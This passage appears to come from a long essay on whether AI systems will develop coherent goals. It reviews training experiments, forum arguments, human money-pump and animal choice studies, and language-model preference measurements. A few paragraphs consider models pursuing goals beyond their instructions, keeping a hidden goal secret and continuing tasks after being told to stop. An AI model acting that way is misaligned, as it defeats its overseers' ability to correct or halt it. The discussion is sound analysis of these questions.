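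The real agents followed similar patterns. After the second stage of training, they still valued the features they had learned to value in the first. If both goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to the type of neural network they used. Their full model, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

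The experiment used one kind of network, one kind of task and a single training run per agent, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well. It would be rash to apply the numbers to a large language model. But the experiment does distinguish having consistent preferences from having the preferences that developers rewarded, which the argument about training tends to treat as the same. An agent can emerge from training with the first and not the second. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* makes a similar argument from evolution, which selected mammals for reproductive success and gave them separate attachments to play, friendship and love. Training can even create gaps in an agent's preferences if the reward favours them, as it did for Thornley's agents that choose at random between short and long lives.

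### Coherent tasks and coherent minds

Thane Ruthenis, who argued that far-sighted drives will take over a mind, also has an argument for coherence that doesn't depend on drives. A complicated task may take thousands of actions, in several fields and over many weeks, and all of them have to serve the same end. The longer and more varied the task, the more closely the system doing it must resemble an agent whose goal is to complete it. Ruthenis concluded that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than from minds, and that AI companies are selecting for coherence because they want systems that can handle longer tasks.

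1a3orn mostly agreed but drew a more comforting conclusion. A trained language model is a fixed set of numbers, and each use starts a new run with its own instruction. One run might negotiate a rent upwards for a landlord while another negotiates a different rent downwards for a tenant. Each run could be entirely consistent, yet no single ranking of high and low rents describes both. According to 1a3orn, many accounts of AI risk assume that the model itself will acquire a unified goal. If only the runs are coherent, he suggested, that would be good news, and researchers could turn to other dangers.

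Another forum participant gave an argument for coherence in the model too. AI research is a search for programs that can do many different things, all of which require well-organised plans, so the search should favour programs with a general tendency towards coherence. This is a convincing explanation of where a general planning ability comes from, but it doesn't show that the plans will share a goal, just as an architect's skill at organising building projects doesn't show which house the architect would like to live in.

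In the discussion under 1a3orn's post, one participant said that early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, consistently seemed to like completing tasks, and saw this as a trait of the model in a given context, not just a quirk of one run. 1a3orn replied that a system that really liked completing tasks would try to get more of them, perhaps by persuading its users to assign some, and that models didn't do this. They seemed to want only to carry out the instruction they were given. The participant disagreed, citing experiments on o3 and an older Claude model in which the experimenters had varied the set-up to rule out confusion and simple obedience. The participant thought the results made sense only if the models had preferences that extended beyond the current task, and expected that training on tasks lasting several weeks would produce more such preferences, because that work requires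 a system to keep track of distant results. The models discussed date from 2024 and 2025, so neither side's observations are strong evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Customers may also pay for some forms of consistency and not for others, a distinction made in the same discussion by a researcher who trains models to keep secrets. To be worth much commercially, a highly capable AI would have to stick to a goal for a long time, even when other people tried to trick it into emptying its bank account. It would not have to withstand somebody with full control over the model and its surrounding software, or keep an aim hidden without having been trained to. As a test, the researcher proposed training a model to deny knowing some fact, such as the result of the 2024 US elections, and then seeing how hard it is to get the fact out of it. The researcher guessed that this would stay fairly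 easy, and saw no reason why smarter models should be much better at keeping the secret. An AI with a hidden goal would need a similar ability to keep secrets, and developers have little commercial reason to provide it.

### What consistency costs

All these arguments include the benefits of coherence but leave out its drawbacks. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Bales argues that an advanced system might reasonably remain exploitable, because removing every vulnerability has limited benefits and its own drawbacks. Suppose one in a thousand of Assistant-Bot's million users pays an extra $1 a week for morning classes they can't attend. Refunding every dollar would cost the developer $52,000 a year. A $200,000 retraining run would take almost four years to pay for itself, and might make the program worse at something else. The developer would probably leave the program alone or add a rule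 to block that one purchase.

Coherence also takes computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many ordinary decision problems are intractable, meaning no practical amount of computing can find the best answer. Brown and Young's mazes had only 64 squares, so a computer with a map could quickly work out the best move from each square. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30, which is far too many to go through one by one. People manage with rules of thumb, and an AI with a deadline will have to as well. Rules of thumb that work well separately can still contradict each other. A trading program that acts on a slightly inconsistent rule within a millisecond may make more money than one that takes an hour to reach a consistent answer, and competition will then favour the inconsistent program.

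These costs limit the pressure toward coherence but don't reverse it. Developers have a reason to keep removing inconsistencies until the next repair costs more than it saves. More repairs will become worthwhile as computing gets cheaper and as people trust AI with larger sums. An error that wastes $1 a week is tolerable in a gym assistant, but a similar error in a pension fund is not. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend studying the mechanisms inside AI systems and the economic and evolutionary forces acting on them. They consider expected-utility theory only weakly informative about how such systems will behave.

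Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid building systems that pursue goals beyond their instructions. 1a3orn expects training to converge on systems that carry out each instruction and give very little weight to anything else, because people find such systems useful. A customer who asks a program for a gym membership, for example, doesn't want it to keep improving the membership for the rest of the year. Another participant objected that a user could easily turn such a system into an agent by asking what it would do if it had a certain goal and certain tools, and then carrying out the answer. Companies already build agents in roughly this way, but the user who supplies the goal can also replace it.

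A system of this kind would have preferences over histories. Whether it should continue a half-finished task depends on whether somebody has told it to stop, which is a fact about earlier events and not about the state of the task. Training that scores only finished tasks would work against a preference for stopping when told, because an agent that ignored the order would finish more tasks, whereas training that penalises continuing after such an order would strengthen the preference.

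## Experiments on people and animals

Economists have tested coherence pressure on people by finding subjects with inconsistent preferences and exploiting those inconsistencies to take money from them. People suit this test because they already have goals, can notice a loss and can change how they choose. Biologists have instead studied the results of natural selection, by checking whether animals choose consistently between foods.

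### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The usual test uses a pair of bets, such as these:

- The P bet (for "probability") gives an 81% chance of £4 and otherwise nothing.
- The $ bet gives a 19% chance of £18 and otherwise nothing.

The P bet pays £3.24 on average and the $ bet pays £3.42. Subjects choose between the two bets and separately say how much money each is worth to them. Many choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, which is called a preference reversal. Few do the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, suggested that people price a bet by starting with the prize and adjusting downwards. Someone who starts at £18 and adjusts too little will name too high a price.

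The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but paying subjects according to their answers hardly changed the overall rate of reversals. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz later re-analysed the experimental data and found that payment does help if it gives people a reason to state their true values. Under those conditions, stable preferences and random errors were enough to explain the results. Some reversals may therefore be mistakes by people with coherent underlying preferences, who could correct them without changing what they want.

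### Taking money from people who reverse

Suppose someone prefers the P bet but prices the $ bet at £5 and the P bet at £3. A trader can exploit this in three steps:

1. Sell them the $ bet for £5.
2. Swap it for the P bet, which they prefer.
3. Buy the P bet back for £3.

They now have no bet and £2 less than before. The pump works only if they will pay £5 for the $ bet, and people often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If £5 was the least they would accept for the $ bet, they could refuse to buy it at that price.

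Economists have studied such trades since at least Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985). In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) required subjects to make the losing trades whenever their choices and prices conflicted. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that people who lost money each time they reversed their preferences quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they also avoided the mistake with new pairs of bets.

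*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) found that the correction extended to imaginary bets, which nobody could exploit, and to bets whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. This is the best evidence that a loss in one setting can make people more consistent in another. But the new choices, like the old ones, were between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one.

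People could have become consistent either by choosing the $ bet or by lowering the price they put on it, and they mainly lowered the price. This gives some support to Grace's expectation that a reformed agent will resemble its earlier self, because the subjects kept their choices and corrected the number that Lichtenstein and Slovic had suspected was wrong. But they may have learned something narrower than consistency. Cherry and Shogren found in 2007 that people who had been through a money pump then put lower values on other long shots, even with no second bet to compare them with. Someone who has learned that long shots are worth less than they seem will stop reversing their preferences, but won't be more consistent about anything else.

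Losing money may not be necessary, since teaching people about money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects in the same 2007 study. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, removed reversals by letting people watch the lotteries being played before they made decisions. But explanation does not always work. In one recorded interview, a subject preferred a bet they had priced at 400 points to another they had priced at 550. The experimenter pressed them hard to lower the second price, but they refused because the lower price would not be the bet's true value.

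### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues argue that people rarely meet an obvious money pump outside the laboratory, except in a confidence trick. People protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, without having to change their preferences. If ordinary trading has the same effect as a money pump, it would be a more widespread source of pressure toward coherent preferences.

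Much of the evidence that experience makes people's choices more consistent concerns the gap between the most they would pay for an item and the least they would accept to sell it. Standard theory allows only a small gap, but experiments often find a large one. List (2003), in *Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?*, studied people who trade sports cards and found the smallest gap among those with the most experience. Trading may have narrowed their gap, or people with a large gap may trade less and give up sooner. Experience also does not remove every inconsistency. List had found a year earlier that professional card dealers could still value a larger collection less than a smaller one.

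Laboratory auctions avoid the problem of who stays in the market, but their prices can draw bids and asks together even when nobody has learned anything about what the item is worth to them. Many experiments use a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid. In the selling version, the person with the lowest ask sells at the second-lowest ask. Suppose five buyers bid £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5 for a bet, and five sellers ask £3, £4, £5, £6 and £7. The price is £4 in both auctions. If everyone then moves halfway towards that price, the middle bid rises from £3 to £3.50 and the middle ask falls from £5 to £4.50, which halves the gap between them.

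Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, call this "shaping", and found direct evidence of it in repeated auctions. An experiment with coffee mugs (Knetsch, Tang and Thaler, 2001) also illustrates it. In ten-person second-price auctions, buyers' bids rose with repetition and sellers' asks fell. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest ask set the price instead, bids fell and asks rose, so repetition widened the gap between them. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, bids should have moved in the same direction under both rules, and so should asks.

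Preference reversals may fade for the same reason. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) found that bids generally matched choices after five repetitions of a second-price auction, but subjects' prices also followed earlier market prices. To separate the two effects, Loomes and colleagues used auctions in their 2007 experiment in which the middle bid or ask set the price. They divided 175 students into 33 trading groups and repeated each auction six times. At the end, the students chose between the P bet and the $ bet.

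| Prices used | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, and by the sixth round the gap in market prices was no longer statistically significant. But people reversed their preferences about as often as before. With selling prices, the usual reversals became less common and the opposite kind became more common.

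An auction corrects only the errors that cost somebody money. Suppose a bet is worth £4 to a buyer who bids £6. If the price is £5, the buyer overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £3, the buyer gets a bargain and learns nothing about the mistake. A reversal is even harder to correct this way, because it is a mismatch between a person's prices and their choices, and an auction doesn't compare the two. In Chu and Chu's experiment, the trades were based on both, so subjects lost money immediately when their prices and choices didn't match.

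Experience can also create new inconsistencies. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports two experiments in which people lowered their bids after bad results. Moderate trading eliminated the usual preference reversal, and further trading produced the opposite one. The experiments found little sign that people were following market prices. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, did find shaping, in an experiment that separated price cues from the effect of costly mistakes. Changing the prices people expected changed their valuations. The importance of shaping may therefore depend on the setting.

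Other systems that learn from losses should have similar limits. Exploitation can change a particular choice if it happens repeatedly, causes significant losses and is easy to trace to that choice. There is much less reason to expect it to make a system coherent in general, since a simpler lesson, such as "pay less for long shots", may be enough to stop the losses.

### Gray jays and raisins

Natural selection has had far longer than any experiment to remove harmful inconsistencies from animals' choices. In autumn 1997, a biologist tested twelve wild gray jays, which store food for the winter, in Algonquin Provincial Park in Ontario. Each bird could hop into one of two wire-mesh tubes to collect raisins. The larger reward was always further in, where a bird presumably feels in more danger from predators. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options.

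| Nearer option | Further option | Average share of choices for the nearer option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% |

All twelve birds chose one raisin over two more often than not, and two over three. If they had ranked the options consistently, they should have chosen one raisin over three at least as reliably, but as a group they showed no preference between one and three. Five birds chose three raisins over one more often than not, which would make their preferences circular, but none did so by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of birds tested. The experiment is good evidence against a fixed ranking and weaker evidence of circular preferences.

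The jays may follow a simple rule, such as taking the nearer food unless the other reward is much bigger. One extra raisin isn't enough to tempt them further into the tube, but two might be. The rule would rarely do a jay much harm in the forest, where no one can exploit it by charging the jay to switch between piles of food. The biologist also calculated that choices like these could be adaptive, but only where a wrong choice does little harm.

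### When a circle of choices is the best policy

In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) proved that an animal can prefer food A to B, B to C, and C to A while still gathering food as fast as possible. Their model requires that the foods available now help predict what will be available soon, and that some foods take longer to handle than others.

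The full model includes the chances that foods will disappear and reappear, but a simpler case with fixed times conveys the idea. Suppose an animal has ten minutes to feed and finds two of these three foods.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Disappears if not started within |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 3 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| C | 6 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

- With A and B, the animal should start with A. It finishes after four minutes, when B is still there, and gets 8 units of energy. If it started with B, A would be gone and it would get only 3.
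- With B and C, it should start with B. It finishes after two minutes, in time for C, and gets 9 units. Starting with C would give it only 6.
- With A and C, it can eat only one of them, because each disappears while it is eating the other. It should take C, for 6 units instead of 5.

So the animal takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though it always picks the plan that yields the most energy. Its preferences would look circular to an observer who recorded only its first bites. But nobody could exploit these choices to make it give up food for nothing, because it would consider any trades on offer when planning.

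In *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (Nature News, 2014), the economist Herbert Gintis said there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" about the results, because the animal really has more than three options. "A with B still to come" is a different option from "A with nothing to follow". Maurice's holidays were redescribed in the same way, but here the redescription has independent support, because the difference changes how much the animal eats. The model is therefore a reason for care in measuring preferences, not evidence that selection favours incoherent ones, since the animal's preferences between amounts of energy are coherent.

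The model may not explain the jays' choices either. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) points out that the model produces such violations only when options might be unavailable later, whereas the biologist replaced the raisins after every visit. However, the jays might have been using habits suited to a less reliable food supply. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist, told Nature News that animals usually decide whether to eat one item or keep looking, so choosing between two items at once may be unusual for them.

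### Hunger, noise and other species

An animal's condition can also make its choices look inconsistent. A hungry bird and a well-fed one may reasonably choose differently, and an experiment that offers richer food in one test than in another can change how hungry the birds are. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), starlings' choices looked irrational only when such differences were present. Hunger is a less obvious explanation for the jays' choices, since they were storing the raisins. A follow-up with jays and bees, *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002), again found that their choices depended on the other options available. Adding an unattractive third option increased their preference for whichever of the other two was more similar to it.

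Many other animals choose consistently. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (2017) found no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards of different sizes or probabilities. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male flies ranked genetically distinct groups of females in a single order, and that following this order gave them more offspring. We would expect this if selection removes inconsistencies that matter for reproduction, but choosing by a single cue, such as size, would also produce a consistent ranking.

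The same species can be consistent in one task and not in another. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (2023), the worms' choices between foods fitted a utility function. Yet *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019) reports reliably circular preferences among three odours at particular doses. Consistency can also vary with hunger. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017), monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry, and one of them made circular choices when it was full.

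Real inconsistency can also be useful when a brain makes random errors. In a series of experiments, people judged options from a run of samples and tended to discard information about whichever option was lower at that moment. Suppose option A's samples are 1, 2 and 3, B's are 3, 1 and 2, and C's are 2, 3 and 1. Each option adds up to 6, but if a person counts only the higher sample in each round, A beats B by 5 to 3, B beats C by 5 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The researchers confirmed that people make circular choices in cases like this. They also calculated that choosing this way is more accurate overall than weighing everything equally, provided that noise in the brain corrupts the comparison at a late enough stage. Selection for accurate choices would then preserve the circular choices as long as the noise remained.

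## Measurements of preferences in language models

Language models are convenient subjects for experiments on choice. A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without letting it remember its earlier answers, and can compare weak models with strong ones. But most of these choices have no consequences. The model usually just states which of two imaginary outcomes it would prefer, whereas a gray jay that chose two raisins got them.

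### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 written outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The researchers labelled the two outcomes in each pair A and B and told the model to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the two outcomes in case a model favoured one letter. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely come up.

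A model doesn't always give the same answer, so no fixed utility function can reproduce its choices exactly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next. In their version, the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

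P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.36, and the job as a fry cook has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.64. The variances add up to 1, so the model should pick the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. If both variances were four times as large, the figure would fall to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

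The researchers then compared models of different capability, which they judged mainly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects.

| Test | What it measures | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | How often three randomly chosen outcomes form a circle | Rarer, and below 1% in the largest models |
| Decisiveness | How reliably the model picks the same outcome when asked again or in the other order | Higher |
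| Fit | How often the fitted utilities predict the model's more frequent answer | Higher |
| Expected utility | The difference between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its prizes | Smaller |
| Free choice | How often the model's answer to an open question is the option with the highest fitted utility | Higher, and above 60% in the largest models |

If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its preferences would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

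The expected-utility test compares two ways of measuring the distances between utilities, which need not agree. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof uses lotteries to fix the distances, as when Rome tied with a 70% chance of Paris. The bell-curve model can also infer distances from choices between certain outcomes, placing two outcomes close together if a language model often switches between them. The two kinds of distance agreed more closely in the stronger language models, both for lotteries with stated odds and for events whose odds the model had to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average for the individual candidates. This is evidence that the models' preferences approximately fit expected utility, though the test doesn't examine independence or continuity separately. Mazeika and colleagues require only completeness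 and transitivity to call preferences coherent.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring goal-directedness, because it checks whether models value things for what they lead to. Each of 20 scenarios had two possible starting points and two possible endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, and the good ending follows 70% of the time from one starting point and 20% from the other. A model that valued the starting points only as means should rate them at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' ratings fitted this kind of pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

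### Preferences without cycles can still conflict

When answers vary, the absence of cycles is a fairly weak test. For example, if a model gives 60% of its answers according to the ranking A, B, C and the other 40% according to the ranking C, A, B, its majority choices contain no cycle even though its answers follow two conflicting rankings.

| Comparison | First ranking (60%) | Second ranking (40%) | Overall |
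|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | A, 100% of the time |
| B or C | B | C | B, 60% of the time |
| A or C | A | C | A, 60% of the time |

The model's more frequent answers rank A above B, B above C, and A above C, so they contain no cycle. But if A is better than B and B is better than C, the model should choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B. It chooses A over B every time, but A over C only 60% of the time.

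This requirement is known as strong stochastic transitivity. Writing p(A, B) for the probability of choosing A over B, it states that

if p(A, B) ≥ ½ and p(B, C) ≥ ½, then p(A, C) ≥ the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this requirement on seven open-weight models, using four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the question wording, the item order and the letters labelling the items.

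Random variation alone would produce some violations, so they also simulated answers from a single ranking with random errors. They measured how far p(A, C) fell short of the requirement on average, and subtracted the average shortfall in the simulations. They found an excess in every model and every dataset, even when they held the wording and the order fixed. The excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities, which hardly matters in practice, but about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B choosing whom the car should hit. Some violations were cycles. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

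Newer and larger models didn't always have a smaller excess. Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B had a smaller excess than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and cities, but its excess on the moral dilemmas was more than twice as large.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random errors, including the bell-curve model used in *Utility Engineering*, can explain the answers. This goes too far. Their simulations assume that the errors are equally large for every item, so the experiment rules out only a single ranking with uniform errors. The bell-curve model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −1, and variances of 0.125, 0.125 and 3.875. The formula then gives a 98% chance of choosing A over B but only an 84% chance of choosing A over C, which violates strong stochastic transitivity although each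 outcome has a single mean utility.

They prefer the explanation that each model draws on several consistent rankings, as in the example with A, B and C. They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings and used it to predict answers about pairs they had held back. In most cases it did at least as well as a single ranking. It needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, and one for Gemma 4 31B on everything except jokes. Human answers to the same dilemmas needed between two and three. The researchers acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could produce a similar pattern.

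The factual questions help us interpret such a pattern. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B put it third, and the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. The model seems confused about Denver's size, which we wouldn't call a conflict between its values. Some inconsistency in its moral choices could likewise come from uncertainty about what the options involve.

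### Prices and portfolios

A model can rank items consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models for the most that person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

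The two kinds of answer should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $500 for a flight that costs $400, and up to $450 for one that costs $380. The first flight leaves a surplus of $100 and the second leaves $70, so the first is the better deal by $30. When asked to compare the offers directly, the model should therefore answer that the second flight would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. If it answers that the second flight could cost $10 more and still match it, the two methods lead to different choices of flight.

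Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that one set of dollar values explained all the averages. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the most of these reversals. Answers about a series of small changes also often failed to add up to the answer about the whole change.

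People make much the same mistake when they choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. The researchers didn't put the questions to human subjects, so it is unknown whether the models are worse than people at this. The models were also estimating somebody else's preferences, so their inconsistency doesn't establish that they have inconsistent preferences of their own, though it matters to anyone who lets an AI agent book flights.

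Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, instead asked twelve models which investments they themselves preferred. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models ranked portfolios consistently. Depending on the model, 86% to 100% of the tested chains of three were transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one worse in both respects.

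The models did less well when the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. This shouldn't affect the relative odds of choosing between the original pair, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. (This is not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) Buchanan and Foster scored each model by

2/(1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. A score of 1 means no change. A score of 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of 3, for instance from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1, which would raise the favourite's share of the choices between the original pair from 75% to 90%. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. Such a change usually leaves the favourite the same, so it is compatible with a nearly perfect score for transitivity. Jays and honeybees were affected by unattractive third options too.

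All twelve models avoided risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe their choices with the formula

utility = r − β(s² + r²),

where r is the expected return in percent, s is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Take a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 9% and 30%. With Qwen 3 8B's β of about 0.003, the riskier portfolio has the higher utility, at about 6.1 against 4.6. With Ministral 3 8B's β of about 0.011, the safer one wins easily, at 3.6 against −1.8. Both attitudes are consistent, so coherence alone doesn't predict which portfolio a model will buy.

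### Whether forced choice creates completeness

Most of these experiments don't let a model answer that it has no preference. An agent with preferential gaps would still have to reply A or B, so critics can object that the apparent completeness comes from the format. The objection clearly applies to Buchanan and Foster's completeness score, which is the probability that a model answers with one of the permitted letters. A model that picked letters at random would score perfectly.

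The objection has less force against the measure of decisiveness in *Utility Engineering*. An instruction to answer A or B can't make a model choose the same option again after the researchers swap the options' letters. Larger models chose the same option more often, so they had more preferences that were stable under repeated questioning.

The pairs without a stable answer are harder to interpret. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer A regardless of the order of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as an expression of indifference. They average the answers over both orders, which produces a 50-50 split, and found that utilities fitted to these averages predicted other choices better. But a preferential gap would produce the same split. To distinguish it from indifference, a researcher would have to improve one option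 slightly, as in Thornley's ice cream example.

A good fit to the bell-curve model doesn't show that a system's preferences have no gaps, because the model can represent a gap as a large variance. Suppose mint has a mean of 0, mint with chips has a mean of 1, and both have a variance of 0.125. The formula predicts that mint with chips will beat plain mint 98% of the time. If pistachio has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, it ties with plain mint, and mint with chips beats it only 54% of the time. These numbers describe a gap between pistachio and mint almost perfectly, but the fitted model still places all three flavours in a single order.

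Testing for strong stochastic transitivity can detect preferential gaps that the bell curves hide. Someone who always takes mint with chips over mint, but picks at random between pistachio and either of them, violates it without having cyclic preferences. Having several rankings can also amount to having incomplete preferences, as with the two utility functions for the egg and the album. In the earlier example, both rankings put A above B but disagree about where C belongs. By Thornley's standard, that model prefers A to B and has no preference between C and either of them. Some of the multiple rankings that Chawla and colleagues found may therefore be preferential gaps. If so, the completeness comes from counting the more frequent answer as the preference at least as much as from forcing the model to answer.

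### Whether models work for what they rank highly

Whether a model will do anything to bring outcomes about matters more to the argument about dangerous AI than whether it can rank them. *Utility Engineering* tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. However, a model that names a painting is still only stating a choice, not acting on it.

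Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a test in which a model's preferences could affect how well it performed. They first measured the preferences of seven models in four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different nationalities, saving the lives of animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

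The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. They were told that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which version was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

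| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high, against outcome ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator, against "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes comes from 8,400 pairs of texts and is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, whereas telling the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of them. The length of the reports on technical failures supports the judges' verdicts. Telling the models to try hard added an average of 66 words, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two.

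Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations for why promising models a preferred outcome didn't improve their work over a baseline. The models weren't already doing their best, since a direct instruction improved their work over the same baseline. Larger differences in utility had no more effect than small ones, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference. The models weren't ignoring the promised outcomes, because harmful ones made their work worse. However, that effect may have a special explanation, since the researchers chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

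This is good evidence that a consistent ranking is not enough to make a model pursue what it ranks highly, but weaker evidence that the models have no goals. Developers want an assistant to work equally hard for every legitimate customer, and a model trained to do so might ignore the prize because its goal is to follow instructions. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost. They cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Stated preferences may carry over to decisions that resemble the original questions without affecting effort.

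### How the results fit together

A single hypothetical model could produce most of these results. Suppose it answers according to the ranking A, B, C 60% of the time and C, A, B otherwise. Its more frequent answers contain no cycles, and one utility function predicts all of them. *Utility Engineering* measured fit this way, but the same function predicts only 73% of the model's individual replies. The model also badly violates strong stochastic transitivity. The strength of its preferences might vary with how somebody asks, so its prices wouldn't add up. If it also works equally hard on any task, offering it A as a prize won't improve its essays.

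Averaging has a similar effect when different wordings produce different rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, relabelled the options or inserted the questions into long programming tasks. But average utilities for a whole list of outcomes can be very stable while the answers for closely matched pairs keep changing, because a model will rank very different outcomes, such as an asteroid strike and a kayak, the same way in any language.

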